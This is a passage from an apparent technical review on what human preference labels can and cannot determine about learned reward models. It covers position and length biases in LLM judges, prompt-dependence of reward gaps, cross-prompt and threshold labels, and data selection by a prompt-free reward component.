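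The cycle condition can't reveal this error, because the log-odds are still differences between scores. Xing proves the general case, in which attention is the same for every pair and the defaults are score differences. A Bradley-Terry reward then fits the log-odds exactly, but it includes the habit. So passing a cycle test is no evidence that the labels are unbiased.

Adding a term for a suspected bias to the model doesn't by itself separate that bias from quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that judge other models' answers. Its statistical model gives each answer a quality score and adds a coefficient times a measure of how elaborate the answer is. Raising the quality score of every elaborate answer by some amount and lowering the coefficient by the same amount leaves all the predictions unchanged. In 48 sets of real judgments,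 the likelihood was completely flat in this direction, and it stayed flat with 26 times as many comparisons.

A model with a prior, which states in advance which values are likely, will still produce a coefficient. Xu and colleagues show that their prior treats the part of apparent quality that varies with elaboration as bias. This is right if elaborate answers are no better on average. In a test where they had made quality independent of elaboration, the correction helped five cheaper judges find more of the five best answers out of 30, raising the share found by 0.20 to 0.32. But in simulations it began to do harm once the correlation between quality and elaboration passed a threshold of 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up, because it removed too much real quality along with the bias.

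### Attention and the true gap enter as a product

Without a default, D = k × T, so the labels determine only the product. Attention plays the role of 1/s, where s is the noise scale discussed earlier. If attention is the same for every pair, only the unit of the reward is unknown. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* has a similar ambiguity, since multiplying all the mean rewards and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every preference probability unchanged.

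Attention that differs between pairs can do more harm. In Xing's earlier three-response example, Bradley-Terry training ranked b above a although most annotators preferred a. The log-odds in that example could come from true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for a, b and d, with attention levels of 0.3 for a and b, 0.15 for a and d, and 1.5 for b and d. The majority is then right about every pair, but the fitted ranking is wrong because annotators notice the difference between b and d much more easily than the others.

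Unlike a default, an unknown attention level can't reverse a preference. If there are no defaults, the response that wins more than half the time is better. But the labels determine nothing about the sizes of the gaps, because any reward that agrees with every majority fits the labels if each pair's attention is set to k = D/T.

Low attention increases the number of labels needed to decide which of two responses is better, even when the level of attention is known. Xing derives a minimum for this number. If the true gap is either 1 or −1 and the developer accepts a 5% risk of error, the minimum is 4 labels when attention is 1 and 325 when it is 0.1. When attention is low, the minimum grows with the inverse square of attention. With zero attention and no default, each label is a fair coin toss, so no number of labels is enough.

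### Response times and gaze

Xing reanalysed a dataset from *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making* (Tavares, Perona and Rangel, 2017) to look at these quantities directly. At the start of each block of trials, participants saw a tilted target bar for five seconds. They then saw two bars at a time and chose the one whose angle was closer to the target's. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap, which runs in steps from −3 to 3, is known. The dataset contains 31,854 choices by 25 participants, with response times and eye movements.

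Each additional step in the true gap raised the log-odds of choosing the better bar by 1.14 in the pooled data, and by 0.45 to 2.70 for individual participants. At a gap of one step, ignoring any default, the least sensitive participant would choose correctly about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. The range in log-odds is a sixfold difference in k in Xing's model, though it may reflect eyesight or effort as well as attention.

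A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the gap's size, which is little for any one choice but far more than the choice itself carried. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap.

Like a default, gaze was associated with a shift in choices at a given true gap. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other went with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a full step in the gap. Xing cautions that people may also look longer at the bar they are already about to choose. To test whether gaze itself affects choice, an experimenter has to shift people's attention, and Tavares and colleagues designed a second experiment to do this.

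Comparing angles is also much simpler than comparing two essays, so the figures may not apply to preference labels. Xing notes that response time depends on difficulty too. An annotator may be slow because two responses are equally good or because a large difference is hard to find. The experiment varied the size of the gap but not how hard a gap of a given size was to find, so it doesn't show that response times can distinguish these cases.

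### Preferences and ways of choosing

The same problem arises beyond pairwise labels. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns the reward into behaviour. Even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function fits, because the planner might produce that behaviour whatever the reward is.

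One might hope to exclude such contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, three odd explanations are about as simple as any that fit:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the behaviour anyway.
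- The person wants exactly to do what they do, and plans perfectly.
- The person wants the opposite, and always picks the worst option.

They argue that an explanation most people would accept is longer, because it has to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is informal, and the paper presents it as a conjecture. The result about opposites is more secure, because reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner preserves the behaviour and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

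In Xing's model, the planner corresponds to the default and the attention, which together turn a true gap into a choice probability. An annotator with attention −1 and a true gap of −1 would also produce D = 1. Xing excludes this by requiring attention to be zero or positive, which assumes that annotators don't systematically prefer what they consider worse. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative assumptions". They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. They hope that a small set will be enough.

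Some assumptions about how people choose have testable consequences. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) compare two accounts of how people judge short clips of behaviour. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. People should prefer the first clip if they add up the rewards within each, and the second if they judge how far each driver departs from the best possible decisions. They found that the second account predicted human preferences better in a grid-world task and led to rewards that better matched people's interests. Data can favour one account over another when each restricts what it can predict. A model with a free default for every pair fits any set of probabilities, so no such test can count against it.

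### Restrictions that help

Position bias is the clearest case in which a restriction makes a default identifiable. Suppose attention is 1 and a judge adds the same amount κ to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. If the log-odds for a are 1.5 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, then

T + κ = 1.5 and T − κ = 0.5,

so T = 1 and κ = 0.5. Collecting both orders works even if κ differs between pairs, because each pair supplies its own two equations. It doesn't remove a default that follows the response, such as a habit of choosing longer answers, because that default favours the same response in both orders. This is why Xu and colleagues can identify their judges' position bias but not their bias towards elaboration.

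If κ is the same for every pair, random order helps even when each pair appears in only one order. Either response is equally likely to come first, so the true gap in favour of the first response averages zero over many pairs, and the average log-odds for the first response equal κ.

When responses are not shown in random order, a preference for one position can be ambiguous. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that human annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They suggest that stronger language models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators may favour what they read last. Separate helpfulness ratings also favoured the second response more often, in 39.3% of tasks against 33.9% for the first. But annotators saw both responses when giving these ratings, so the ratings may share any position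 bias.

Loops of comparisons can also reveal a common position bias, κ. Each step around a loop counts as +1 if the response being left came first in that comparison and −1 if it came second. The true gaps cancel around the loop, so the log-odds sum to κ times the total count. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *DIAL* that κ is identifiable exactly when some loop has a nonzero count. For example, suppose a, b and d have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, κ is 0.4, and the judge sees a before b, b before d and a before d. The log-odds are 0.9, 0.9 and 1.4, and 0.9 + 0.9 − 1.4 = 0.4, which equals κ because the count is 1. Any loop of three works, since three steps of +1 or −1 can't sum to zero. However, unequal attention also produces nonzero loop sums, and this calculation would wrongly count them as position bias. Showing the same pair in both orders avoids that risk if attention doesn't depend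 on the order.

Averaging the choices over both orders is not enough. Suppose T = 1 and κ = 3. The judge chooses a 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.20 rather than 1. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *OSCAR* that a strong position bias can therefore look like low attention. If a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time, its fitted sensitivity to small differences in quality falls to about 36% of the true value. Their formula closely matched the loss of sensitivity in 15 language-model judges on held-out prompts. On MT-Bench, including position in the model moved GPT-4 from below claude-v1 to first place, in line with human votes.

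A single κ per judge is still an approximation, because position bias can vary with the criterion being judged. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that judges favoured the first response on average, with a position score of +0.14. The score was +0.20 when they assessed relevance and +0.06 when they assessed naturalness.

Restrictions on other biases often leave one number undetermined. Ferrara and colleagues give each annotator a single bias towards a chosen attribute. If enough annotators judge the same pairs, their votes determine the differences between their biases, but not the amount of bias they all share. Suppose the log-odds of choosing a response with the attribute are 2 for one annotator and 1 for another. Their biases could be 2 and 1 if the attribute adds nothing to the reward, or 1 and 0 if it adds 1.

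Their method in effect treats the shared level as bias, so the trained language model shows the attribute about as often as it did before training. In the test with signed answers, this removed 81 to 95% of the shift that DPO caused. That choice was correct in this test because the researchers had planted the bias. With real annotators, the method removed about half of the increase in length under DPO, but some of that increase may have been a real improvement. Ferrara and colleagues call this choice a normative decision that the labels do not determine.

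Comparing AI judges with people has the same limit. In *PRIMEAPE*, the AI judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons and humans in 60.2%. The difference suggests that the judges favour length more than people do, but neither figure measures how much of people's preference for longer responses is a bias.

Even when no restriction fixes the default exactly, a limit on its size can be useful. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend keeping every reward that fits the data and choosing the decision whose worst outcome across those rewards is least bad. Suppose attention is 1 and no default exceeds 0.5 in either direction. Log-odds of 1 then imply a true gap between 0.5 and 1.5, so a is better. Log-odds of 0.3 imply a gap between −0.2 and 0.8, so either response could be better. If attention could be anywhere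 from 0.5 to 1, the first range widens to between 0.5 and 3, but a is still better.

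## Which further labels would settle which unknown

Most of the splits so far assumed that the total gaps were known under every prompt. Real datasets rarely include all of these gaps, so the network has to extrapolate most of them. Some kinds of label would replace these extrapolations with evidence, and others would determine the reward's level or unit. But no combination of labels that depend only on the total reward can determine the offset between u and v.

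### Most pairs have labels under one prompt

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a typical dataset. Two different language models respond to each prompt, and three to five annotators compare the responses. More than 6,400 people took part, but they judged each pair only under the prompt it answers. Extra annotators would improve the estimate of the reward gap between the two responses under that prompt, but not under any other.

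Data like these can't rule out a reward that ignores prompts completely. Suppose r is the true reward and each response y in the dataset belongs to exactly one prompt, x(y). Define a reward that depends on the response alone:

r_blind(y) = r(x(y), y).

If a and b both belong to prompt x, then

r_blind(a) − r_blind(b) = r(x,a) − r(x,b) = D(x,a,b).

The prompt-blind reward therefore reproduces every preference probability in the dataset. The argument fails only for responses such as "yes" or "42", which can appear under many prompts and should get a different reward under each.

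Testing on new pairs from the same source may not expose the problem either. An explanation of vaccines reveals most of what its prompt asked, so a network could score each response by how well it answers the question it seems to address. Such a network would do well on held-out pairs but give the wrong preference when the same two responses appear under a different request.

Suppose annotators have compared the earlier four-paragraph and two-sentence vaccine explanations only under the request for detail, where the gap is 3. These three reward models fit the labels equally well.

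| Reward model | Gap under the request for detail (labelled) | Gap under the plain question | Gap under the request for a summary | Logistic centre with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the prompt | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reacts moderately | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Reacts strongly | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The rule for choosing v is the same in every row, but v ranges from 0 to 3 because the networks extrapolate differently. This uncertainty is in addition to the offset and can affect any rule that averages over replaced prompts.

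### Do reward models respond to the prompt?

Mao and colleagues measured these extrapolated gaps directly in their prompt-replacement test. For pairs from two datasets that QRM-Llama3-8B had seen in training, they plotted the gap under the original prompt beside the mean and standard deviation of the gaps under randomly drawn prompts. The gaps under random prompts stayed centred on the original gaps.

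That result is worrying because a random prompt usually has nothing to do with either response, so we might expect the reward gap between the two to shrink towards zero. But the test measures only how much the reward model's gaps change. Without human labels for the replaced prompts, we can't tell how much they should change. An annotator who had to choose between two irrelevant answers might still pick the better-written one. The test also covers only one reward model.

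A stronger test needs prompts under which the better response is known. Zhou and Li (2026) built such a test in *RMGAP*. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a new prompt for each response, describing a situation in which that response would be the most suitable. Each prompt was reworded twice, so each task has four responses and 12 prompts.

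One item asks what armed robbery is. The reward model has to score a terse, formal definition above a long, casual explanation when the prompt is about preparing legal documents, and below it when the prompt is about a community safety workshop for teenagers.

A reward that ignores the prompt gets exactly half of these comparisons right, assuming no ties. For any two responses in an item, each should win under its own prompt, but this reward prefers the same one both times, so it is right only once. When the task is to pick the best of the four responses, it always picks the same one, so it is right 25% of the time.

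Zhou and Li tested 24 model configurations. The best accuracy was 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% at picking one response from four. The medians were about 60.6% and 37.0%.

The pair accuracies also show how often preferences change in the right direction. For each pair, the reward model can switch its preference correctly between the two prompts, switch it the wrong way round, or keep the same preference under both. A correct switch gives two right answers, a wrong switch gives none, and no switch gives one. So

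share of correct switches − share of wrong switches = 2 × accuracy − 1.

This difference is about 40 percentage points for the best model and 21 for the median model. If the best model never switched the wrong way, it would have switched correctly for 40% of pairs and kept the same preference for the other 60%.

A score near chance doesn't prove that a model ignores the prompt. RM-Mistral-7B scored 50.01% on pairs and 25.15% on sets of four, almost exactly what a prompt-blind reward would get. But Zhou and Li also checked whether each model ranked the four responses identically under all three wordings of a prompt, which a prompt-blind reward would always do. Even the most consistent of the 24 configurations did so only 60.4% of the time, so the wording affected the rankings of all of them. RM-Mistral-7B's rankings changed too, but the changes had almost nothing to do with the style that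 the prompt called for.

Language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the quality control, and people inspected a random 20% of the items. The correct answers therefore come from how each prompt was designed, not from measured human log-odds. They can be used to check the sign of a gap but not its size, and they cover only style, in English. Within those limits, the results are better evidence than random replacement provides that many reward models respond too little, or in the wrong way, to the request in a prompt.

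### Labelling the same pair under several prompts

One remedy is to have annotators compare the same two responses under more prompts. The log-odds of their choices under prompt x_k equal the gap D(x_k,a,b), so unlimited labels under K prompts determine K gaps. Labels under both the plain question and the request for a summary would distinguish all three reward models in the vaccine table.

To predict the gap under a new prompt, a developer still has to assume something about how gaps vary between prompts, for instance that a request for "plenty of detail" has nearly the same effect as a request for "a thorough answer". That assumption is often reasonable, but a finite set of prompts can't establish it for every possible request.

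Measuring a gap accurately also takes many labels. If n annotators choose independently and each prefers a with probability p, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is roughly

1 / √(n p (1 − p)).

For a gap of 1, where p is 0.73, a hundred labels give a standard error of about 0.23. Five labels give about 1, as large as the gap itself. Measuring one pair under three prompts, at a hundred labels per prompt, would take 300 labels, and a typical dataset uses that many for dozens of pairs. In practice, developers would spread labels over many pairs and prompts and rely on the network to combine them.

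Mao and colleagues tried a cheaper method on half of SHP, a preference dataset. They repeated a pair with an extra instruction in the prompt that reversed the preference. If annotators had preferred the longer response, the new prompt also asked for the shortest possible response, and the shorter one became the winner. Otherwise, it asked for the longest possible response. They needed no new annotators because the instruction was meant to settle which response should win.

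A small reward model trained in the ordinary way did worse with the extra labels. Its average score on RewardBench, a test of reward model accuracy, was 46.4% with the reversed pairs and 52.0% without them. Mao and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, because preferences about length were easier to learn than the original ones. Even when labels under a second prompt can determine a gap in principle, the network can still learn a shortcut, so a developer needs to check the trained model's gaps as well as the coverage of its data. These instructions also varied only one thing, which probably matters, because a single shortcut would be less useful on prompts as varied as those in RMGAP.

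### Comparing responses to different prompts

Labels for one pair under several prompts still don't determine the prompt-level shift f(x), which cancels out of every comparison within a prompt. Comparisons across prompts can. An annotator sees response a with its prompt x1 and response b with its prompt x2, and decides which response is better for its own prompt. Suppose the probability of choosing a is

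sigmoid(r(x1,a) − r(x2,b)).

Adding f(x) to every reward changes these log-odds by f(x1) − f(x2). The predictions stay the same only if f(x1) = f(x2). If chains of these comparisons link all the prompts, f must have the same value for every prompt, so only one constant remains undetermined. When comparisons already connect the responses to each prompt, linking K prompts takes only K − 1 comparisons between prompts.

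The two reward functions for the sky example in the first section agree on every comparison within a prompt, but they differ when an annotator compares the single sentence written for the child with the paragraph written for the physics student. The first function gives them 2 and 3, so the sentence should win 27% of the time. The second gives them 12 and −2, so the sentence should win almost every time. A modest number of these labels would show which function is right.

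People can compare responses to different prompts. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, collected 2,000 human comparisons, some between responses to the same prompt and others between responses to different prompts. Annotators could also call the two equal. For summaries of Reddit posts, agreement between people was lower across prompts (62%) than within them (69%), but for general requests for help it was nearly the same (68.8% and 70.1%). If two responses each lost the comparison under their own prompt, a cross-prompt label can show which of them was better, while ordinary labels can't.

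Lower agreement suggests that cross-prompt labels may be noisier, in which case their log-odds are on a different scale from within-prompt log-odds. A developer can correct for this by comparing two responses to one prompt, a and b, with the same response e to another prompt. Suppose the within-prompt reward gap of a over b is 1, and the log-odds of being preferred to e are 1.3 for a and 0.8 for b. These log-odds differ by 0.5 instead of 1, so cross-prompt log-odds must be doubled to match the within-prompt scale. The reward of a is then 2.6 higher than that of e. This assumes that both cross-prompt comparisons are equally noisy.

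The prompt levels that the labels determine can also depend on how the question is worded. Bansal and colleagues asked their AI annotator which response better answered its own instruction. A perfect list of four fruits could then beat a mediocre answer to a medical question. If annotators were instead asked which response does its reader more good, the medical answer might win.

Sun and colleagues recommend cross-prompt comparisons for another reason: the differences in reward tend to be larger and therefore easier to judge. Assuming normally distributed rewards, they calculate that an annotator of fixed ability picks the better response 67.5% of the time when the rewards have a variance of 1 and 77.8% of the time when the variance is 4. If the rewards of responses to one prompt have a variance of 1 and the average rewards of different prompts have a variance of 3, comparing across prompts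 would raise accuracy from 67.5% to 77.8%.

Their experiments used 40,000 simulated labels for each reward model, with another reward model as the annotator. Training on cross-prompt labels improved the selection of the best of 500 responses, especially when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality. f(x) has no effect on this selection because all 500 responses are to the same prompt, so the benefit must have come from better estimates of the reward gaps between responses to the same prompt. The experiments don't show that the learned prompt levels match human ones, because the labels reflected the simulated annotator's levels. If that annotator had been trained on within-prompt comparisons, its training labels would not have determined those levels.

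### Ratings and thresholds

Absolute ratings determine f(x) as well, because an annotator rates each response on a common scale. Consider the squared error between the rewards and ratings of several responses to one prompt. As *Poolwise* shows, the average error has two parts:

average squared error = variance of the errors + (average reward − average rating)².

Adding f(x) to all the rewards leaves the variance unchanged. Only the second part changes, and it is smallest when the average reward equals the average rating. Training on ratings therefore determines the average reward for each prompt.

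*Poolwise* tests the effect by training three versions of the same reward model on the HelpSteer dataset. One learned the correct average rating for each prompt, one learned averages shuffled between prompts, and the third learned nothing about the averages. Each version then selected the top 30% of responses from a pool covering 1,123 new prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the responses selected by the version with correct averages had human ratings 0.118 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those selected by the version without averages, and 0.111 points higher than those selected by the shuffled version. Within-prompt accuracy did not capture the information the ratings added, since the version without averages was slightly better at comparing responses to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%).

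A convention for the zero point can't replace this information. *Poolwise* also subtracted from each score the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt. This kept every within-prompt ranking the same but lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the three models trained only on pairwise preferences, the drop was 0.15 to 0.33 points. Their original prompt levels must therefore have been informative, even though their labels did not determine them. One likely reason is that the network learned features such as accuracy from within-prompt comparisons and applied them across prompts. Checking whether such levels are useful still requires labels of another kind.

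What a rating means can also depend on how it was collected. About a quarter of the variation in HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings lies between prompts, but almost none does in HelpSteer2. The two datasets differ in their responses, raters and rating instructions, and *Poolwise* can't separate the effects of these differences. If raters judge each response relative to what seems possible for its prompt, their ratings will determine a different f(x) than ratings on a scale shared across prompts.

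A threshold label is a simpler rating in which the annotator says only whether a response is good enough. If the probability of a yes is sigmoid(r(x,y) − t), where t is a known threshold, the reward equals t plus the log-odds of a yes. Measuring this probability for one response per prompt is enough to fix f(x), because connected comparisons give the reward differences between that response and the others. If t is unknown but the same for every prompt, the rewards are determined up to one constant shared by all prompts.

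*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses two thresholds because its model has more unknowns. Each response's reward is normally distributed across people, with mean m and standard deviation s, and comparisons alone do not determine the level or scale of the rewards. When all comparisons are within prompts, each prompt can have its own level and scale.

Let t1 and t2 be the lower and upper thresholds, and let z1 and z2 be the number of standard deviations by which the mean exceeds each of them. The shares of people who consider the response above each threshold reveal z1 and z2. This gives two equations,

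m − t1 = s z1 and m − t2 = s z2,

with the solution

s = (t2 − t1) / (z1 − z2) and m = t1 + s z1.

The two thresholds set the zero and the unit of the scale. For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If 84% of people place a response above the lower threshold and 50% place it above the upper one, then z1 = 1 and z2 = 0, so the response has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.

The proof requires probabilities, so the answers must vary. The paper's experiments created the labels, called anchors, by applying two cut-offs to a score from an external reward model or judge. If the score is fixed, a response always gets the same two labels, so every share is 0% or 100% and the formulas have no finite solution. Any spread the network learns from these labels must then come from how it generalises between responses, not from disagreement about a single response. The external score also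 brings its own prompt levels. If that score came from a model trained only on within-prompt comparisons, those levels would be undetermined, but the anchors would make them look measured. Threshold judgements from many people would avoid both problems.

### Why these labels leave the offset free

Comparison, rating and threshold labels all depend only on the total reward. Moving a response-level shift g(y) from r2 to r1 leaves that total unchanged, as shown earlier, so it doesn't change the probability of any of these labels or the likelihood of a dataset that combines them. The same holds for any offset c(a,b) if v is defined on pairs rather than derived from single-response scores.

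The vaccine pair makes this concrete. Suppose cross-prompt comparisons and ratings have determined all six total rewards, and consider two ways of splitting them.

| Prompt | Total reward of a | Total reward of b | First split: r1 of a and b | Second split: r1 of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for detail | 4 | 1 | 4 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Plain question | 3 | 2 | 3 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Request for a summary | 2 | 3 | 2 and 3 | −1 and 3 |

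In the first split, r2 is 0 for both responses, so v = 0. In the second, r2 is 3 for a and 0 for b, so v = 3. Both splits imply that a under the request for detail beats b under the request for a summary 73% of the time, because their total rewards are 4 and 3, a difference of 1. Both also imply that a has a 73% chance of passing a threshold of 2 under the plain question. All their other predictions about the total rewards are the same too.

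It might seem that comparing a response with itself would help, since r2 is then equal on both sides. An annotator could judge whether the four paragraphs are better as an answer to the request for detail or to the plain question. The log-odds are

r(x1,a) − r(x2,a) = r1(x1,a) − r1(x2,a),

so the label does measure r1 alone. But it measures only how r1 changes between prompts. Adding g(a) to r1 under both prompts leaves the difference unchanged, so the value of r2 for this response remains free.

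Other signals about the same choice have the same limit. Kaufmann and colleagues use response times as a sign of preference strength, but knowing the strength of the total preference is not enough to work out how much of it comes from v.

A developer can determine the split by measuring one component separately. Suppose a program computes a reward by adding a fixed bonus for correct formatting to a neural network's score. Reading the bonus from the program gives r2 exactly, and subtracting it from the total gives r1. The split is well defined here because someone built the reward from two parts. An ordinary reward model has a single output and no separate prompt-free score, so the developer has to define the component before measuring it.

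### Ratings of responses without their prompts

In one natural definition, annotators compare two responses without seeing the prompt. Then v is the log-odds of their choices, and u is the rest of the gap under each prompt. With enough labels, both terms have definite values.

Such labels would be useful for measuring which response people prefer when they see only the text. They would not reveal a component that was already present in the ordinary labels. Any value of v fits the ordinary labels once u is set to D − v, so no result could show that the definition was wrong.

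Annotators who see no prompt will also tend to guess one. If they consider all three vaccine prompts equally likely and choose accordingly, v is the 0.62 calculated earlier. If they think a request for detail is 80% likely, with 10% for each alternative, they choose the longer explanation 86% of the time and v rises to 1.83. If they think a request for a summary is 80% likely, v falls to −0.47.

Blind labels from people could also test whether Mao and colleagues' prompt-free preference label W̃ is realistic. But even a perfect match would not confirm their v, because v generally differs from the log-odds of W̃.

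One advantage of rating single responses instead of comparing them is that the differences between ratings automatically satisfy the cycle condition, so v comes from a prompt-free score. But ratings aren't in units of log-odds. Suppose the longer explanation gets 3.5 points and the shorter one 2.5. If each point counts as 1 unit of log-odds, then v = 1 and u = 0 for the plain question. If each point counts as 2 units, then v = 2 and u = −1. A developer could choose the conversion that makes v predict D most closely, but that would be another rule for choosing the split.

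Scoring responses without their prompts raises similar questions, because the reward model still needs some input. A generic instruction such as "Please respond." is itself a prompt, and using it amounts to choosing a reference prompt at which u is zero. It is also an unusual prompt for a detailed response about vaccines, so the score may be a poor extrapolation.

*Poolwise* reports the correlation between the average reward for a prompt's responses and their average human rating. It was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the original prompts, but between −0.03 and 0.15 when one fixed instruction replaced every prompt. The replacement removed most of the agreement between rewards and human ratings about which prompts had good responses. Responses to the same original prompt still tended to get similar scores, because the responses themselves still reflected the original request.

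### Unknowns, labels and assumptions

The table also includes the position bias and response habits from the previous section, because further labels can settle the position bias more easily than the habits.

| Unknown | Labels that settle it | Assumptions needed |
|---|---|---|
| The total gap D(x,a,b) under a prompt with no labels | Many comparisons of the same pair under that prompt | The Bradley-Terry model holds. Gaps under any remaining prompts are still extrapolations. |
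| Differences in f(x) between prompts | Comparisons across prompts, in chains that link all the prompts | Annotators judge responses to different prompts on one scale, and the developer knows or can estimate the noise. |
| The value of f(x) for every prompt | A rating or threshold label for at least one response to each prompt, with comparisons connecting the rest | The scale or threshold is known and means the same under every prompt, and it measures the same reward as the comparisons. |
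| The mean and spread of each response's reward | Two threshold labels per response, from many people | Rewards vary normally across people, and both thresholds are fixed. |
| A default towards the first or second position | Comparisons of the same pair in both orders | The default follows the position, and attention does not depend on the order. |
| A default towards a kind of response, such as longer ones | Judgements from a source without that default | There is independent evidence that the source is free of it. |
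| The offset c(a,b), or the response-level shift g(y) | A separate measurement of u or v, such as comparisons without the prompt. Labels that depend only on the total reward cannot settle it. | The developer has defined the component, and the measurement matches that definition. |

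## What learned reward components can be used for

Labels on the total reward do not determine the offset, so every reported value of v depends on a convention or a separate measurement. A value set by convention can still be useful. Developers might read v as the size of a bias, use it to choose training data, or subtract it from the reward. Of these uses, only choosing training data has much experimental support.

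### Reading v as the size of a bias

For the vaccine pair, the gaps in favour of the long explanation were 3, 1 and −1. With equal prompt weights, the mean, the median and the logistic centre all give v = 1. A developer can correctly report that the reward model favours the long explanation by 1 on average over these three prompts. Calling this a bias adds the claim that the model shouldn't favour it, and the model's rewards can't support that claim.

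Human labels could. Suppose many annotators compare the two explanations under the same three prompts. If their gaps are also 3, 1 and −1, the reward model agrees with people exactly. If their gaps are 2, 0 and −2, it favours the long explanation by 1 more than people do under every prompt. This excess is a difference between total gaps, so no offset affects it. The reward model's v is 1 in both cases. (The annotators may have habits of their own, so even the excess measures a departure from people's choices, not from true quality.)

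Averaging over many pairs doesn't determine the split. Suppose v rises by 0.5 for every 100 words by which one response is longer than the other. If we move 0.5 per 100 words from v to u, v's slope becomes zero, and if we move 1 per 100 words, it becomes −0.5. The amount moved can even be computed by scoring each response separately, because each response has its own length.

A more direct test is to change a response's length and measure the gap in total reward. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* used a language model to lengthen each response while keeping its content, then to shorten the lengthened version. The language model produced both versions, so traces of rewriting are less likely to explain a preference between them. An ordinary reward model preferred the shorter version in only 24.6% of the helpfulness pairs. This is good evidence that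 the reward model prefers longer responses, and the test doesn't require splitting the reward.

### Choosing training data by v

Mao and colleagues calculate v during training as the logistic centre of the current reward model's gaps, taken as chosen minus rejected. A large positive v means that the model would favour the chosen response even without the prompt. A negative v means that the label contradicts the model's prompt-free preference, so training on it should weaken that preference. Comparisons with v below a threshold go into the next training batch. The others return to the dataset and can be reconsidered a limited number of times.

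The threshold follows the boundary between two clusters of recent v values, so adding the same amount to every v leaves the selection unchanged once the threshold has adjusted. This use therefore requires less information than measuring bias does, because it depends only on the relative positions of the pairs.

Offsets that differ between pairs can still change which pair the method favours, and so can the choice of rule. Suppose one pair has gaps of 8, 0, 0 and 0 under four equally likely prompts, and a second pair has a gap of 1 under all four. The mean gives v = 2 for the first pair and v = 1 for the second, so the method would favour training on the second. The logistic centres are 0.69 and 1, so with them the method would favour the first.

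Selection by v also changes the preferences the reward model learns, because the selection depends on which response won. Suppose 73 of 100 annotators prefer a to b, and v(a,b) is large. If training uses all 27 labels for b but only half of the labels for a, the odds fall from 73:27 to 36.5:27, and the learned gap falls from 1 to 0.3. In general, using a fraction k of the labels for a adds log k to the gap. The same happens across different pairs that share a feature, such as a longer winner. The method therefore in effect subtracts from the log-odds, although it never subtracts v explicitly. This helps if the prompt-free preference is a mistake and does harm if that preference reflects quality.

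#### Two datasets built to mislead

In one experiment, Mao and colleagues built a training set with a length bias. They took every SHP pair in which the longer response had won and added a quarter as many in which the shorter one had won, so the longer response won 80% of the time. They then trained small reward models from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with three random seeds.

Under ordinary training, v rose quickly for pairs with a longer winner and fell for pairs with a shorter one, so the logistic centre picked up the planted preference. Selecting by v raised the average RewardBench score from 50.6% to 55.8%, with a standard deviation of about 1 point between seeds. Guessing would score 50%, so neither model was good. Even with selection, the model scored 45.1% on safety and 31.1% on the difficult chat questions.

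If selection left out half of the pairs that the longer response won, longer responses would win 67% of the remaining comparisons instead of 80%. That correction is appropriate here because the researchers created the imbalance, but in an ordinary dataset, longer responses may win more often partly because they are better.

The other experiment used the length instructions described earlier, which had lowered the RewardBench average from 52.0% to 46.4% under ordinary training. Selection by v raised it to 51.6%, which recovered almost all of the loss but was no better than leaving out the extra labels. Mao and colleagues explain that their method gave the original pairs priority over those with length instructions.

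#### Ordinary preference data

The larger experiments used 300,000 pairs from a public collection and, separately, the SHP dataset. The comparison included RRM, which adds artificial training examples with mismatched prompts and responses. The scores are RewardBench averages over three seeds.

| Training data | Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | Selection by v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
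| 300,000 pairs | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| SHP | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| SHP | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The standard deviations were 0.01 to 0.04, so the gains over ordinary training are unlikely to be noise. When the SHP-trained reward models picked the best of 32 answers from a language model, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 35.8% with ordinary training, 41.1% with RRM and 44.7% with selection by v. After DPO training on answers ranked by the reward models, the win rates were 30.5%, 39.5% and 40.6% respectively, so selection by v had only a small advantage over RRM.

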